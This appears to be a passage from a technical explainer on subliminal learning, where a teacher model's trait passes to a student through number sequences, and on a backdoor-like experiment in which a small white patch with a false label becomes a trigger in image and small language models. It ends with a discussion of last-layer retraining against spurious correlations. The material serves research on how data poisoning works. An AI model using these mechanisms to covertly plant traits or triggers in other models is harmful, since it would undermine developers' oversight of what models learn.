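A short derivation shows why this works when both models start from the same weights. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on number prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference, its first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with the teacher's change is

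$$\Delta^\top J^\top J\,\Delta=\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The step therefore never points away from the teacher's change. It points partly towards that change whenever the change affects the outputs on the training prompts, even if none of the prompts is about wolves. Chen and colleagues derive a similar result for language models that learn from probabilities. In their experiments, the first step pointed in a very different direction from the teacher's vector, and the student needed many steps to recover the vector.

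If the student starts from different weights, a different matrix K describes how its outputs respond to small changes in those weights. The part of its first step that comes from the teacher's trait is then KᵀJΔ, and the dot product of that part with Δ is (KΔ)·(JΔ), which can be negative. The same change in weights also may not produce the same trait in another network.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* analyses a simpler version of the effect with handwritten digits. The teacher learns to classify digits but has some extra outputs that receive no training. A student with the same starting weights learns to copy only those extra outputs on images of random noise. It becomes able to recognise digits without seeing any in training.

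Tang and colleagues found that a shared starting point makes a large difference but is not necessary, whereas *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* argues that it is necessary because the links between a trait and the numbers are essentially arbitrary. Tang and colleagues compared students with control students, which had learned from numbers written by a model without the preference. The starting weights in the table are those before pretraining, so the teacher and student were identical at the start of fine-tuning only in the first row.

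| Teacher and student (Pythia-160M) | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

Part of the signal is also just how often each number appears, which is simpler than a hidden pattern in the sequences. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared with the same frequencies, 40 to 92% of the effect remained between identical Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% between identical OLMo models.

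### When the salient rival stops predicting

A learner can come to rely more on a faint feature, without that feature becoming more salient, if a competing feature stops predicting the label. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Homeopathic Learning* with a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits. They fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a small white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled images of the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. Both the patch and the shapes of the digits 0 to 4 therefore predicted the false label.

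To see whether the network had learned the patch, the researchers added it to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network classified only 9.8% of them as 7s. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 9,000 extra, correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch. This time the network classified 60.5% of the patched test images as 7s, but at most 0.3% of those without the patch. When the researchers instead added the same number of correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the figure for patched images was only 6.2%, so the amount of data did not cause the increase.

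The 500 mislabelled images were the same in both cases. The clean images were counterexamples to the rule that the digits 0 to 4 are sevens, so the patch was the only feature that predicted the false label.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression. Let t be the share of the unusual behaviour that the model attributes to the task, such as the shapes of the digits, and let g be the share that it attributes to the cue. There are n_p examples with both features and n_c clean examples with only the task. In effect, the model minimises

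$$n_p(1-t-g)^2+(a+q\,n_c)\,t^2+c\,g^2$$

Here q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the others, from 0 to 1, and a and c are penalties. A feature with a larger scale needs a smaller weight to have the same effect, so the penalty a on the large task feature is much smaller than the penalty c on the small cue. The solution for the cue is

$$g=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

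With the values that Clarke and colleagues use as an illustration (a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 examples with the cue), and with clean examples that match the others exactly, the share is:

| Clean examples | Share attributed to the cue |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 76% |

These penalties correspond to a task feature with about 5.5 times the scale of the cue. Without clean examples, the cue's share cannot exceed a/(a + c), or about 3%, however many examples contain it. Raising the share further requires a different kind of data, unlike the switches between rules that happen when a dataset simply grows. The formula is only a rough guide, because it does not explain why a large enough set of the original examples was sufficient by itself in some of the experiments.

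The researchers found the same pattern in two small language models, where the cue was part of the prompt. Clean examples helped most when they closely resembled the others in task and format. This may be relevant to the accidental correlates that Murray and colleagues found in Tülu 3. Developers train such models on a mixture of datasets, and the contrast with one dataset can make a minor property of another informative.

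### Features that only the output layer ignored

A network can also represent a feature well while its output layer gives the feature little weight. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the type of bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network could recognise the birds, but the backgrounds usually outweighed them.

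The researchers then retrained only the last layer of a network, using a small set in which each combination of bird and background was equally common. On the standard dataset, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, compared ordinary training with group DRO, a method that focuses on the groups a network handles worst. Before they retrained the last layer, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After retraining, it was 91.1% and 90.0%. Most of group DRO's advantage had therefore come from how the last layer weighted the features.

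These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have been able to recognise birds before they saw Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with a digit, the shortcut, in the top half and the intended feature in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label, the networks got every image in the worst group wrong. A linear probe could still identify the bottom half accurately if it showed clothing or another digit, but not if it showed a car or a truck. When the digit matched the label only 99% of the time, the probe could identify the cars and trucks too.

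Retraining the last layer is still effective, but how well it works depends on the data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) investigated earlier reports that it helps even when the new data are as unbalanced as the training data, and found no improvement over ordinary training when the balance between groups was the same. Methods that seemed to work without group labels did so mainly by balancing the groups indirectly. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that, on medical data, retrained models remained susceptible to shortcuts.

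Like the white-patch experiment, the method therefore relies on making the salient feature less predictive of the label. The network already represents the intended feature, so only the last layer has to change, and a small amount of further training can make the network use a feature it had ignored.

### Which cases count against the claim

None of these experiments refutes the weakest version of the claim, that learners rely more on the more salient of two equally predictive features. Refuting it would require showing that a learner chose a feature it found harder to extract over an equally predictive, easier one. The single pixel was easy to extract, and nobody has tested whether the invisible image features are harder to extract than equally predictive alternatives. These two cases do show that human perception and size in the input are poor measures of salience. The features recovered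 by retraining the last layer were also easy to extract, at least from the trained network.

The white patch and subliminal learning count against a fixed minimum salience below which learners hardly ever use a feature. The patch was equally small in both training sets, but it strongly influenced the learner only once the digits' shapes no longer predicted the false label. In subliminal learning, the student needed a lot of data to pick up the trait, but it had little else to learn because it could already continue lists of numbers much as the teacher did. There may still be a minimum in any particular setting, since Clarke and colleagues' language models needed enough examples with the cue, and some animal preferences never passed to a student. But that minimum depends on the amount of data and on what else predicts the label, so a salience score alone is not enough to conclude that a feature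 is safe to ignore.
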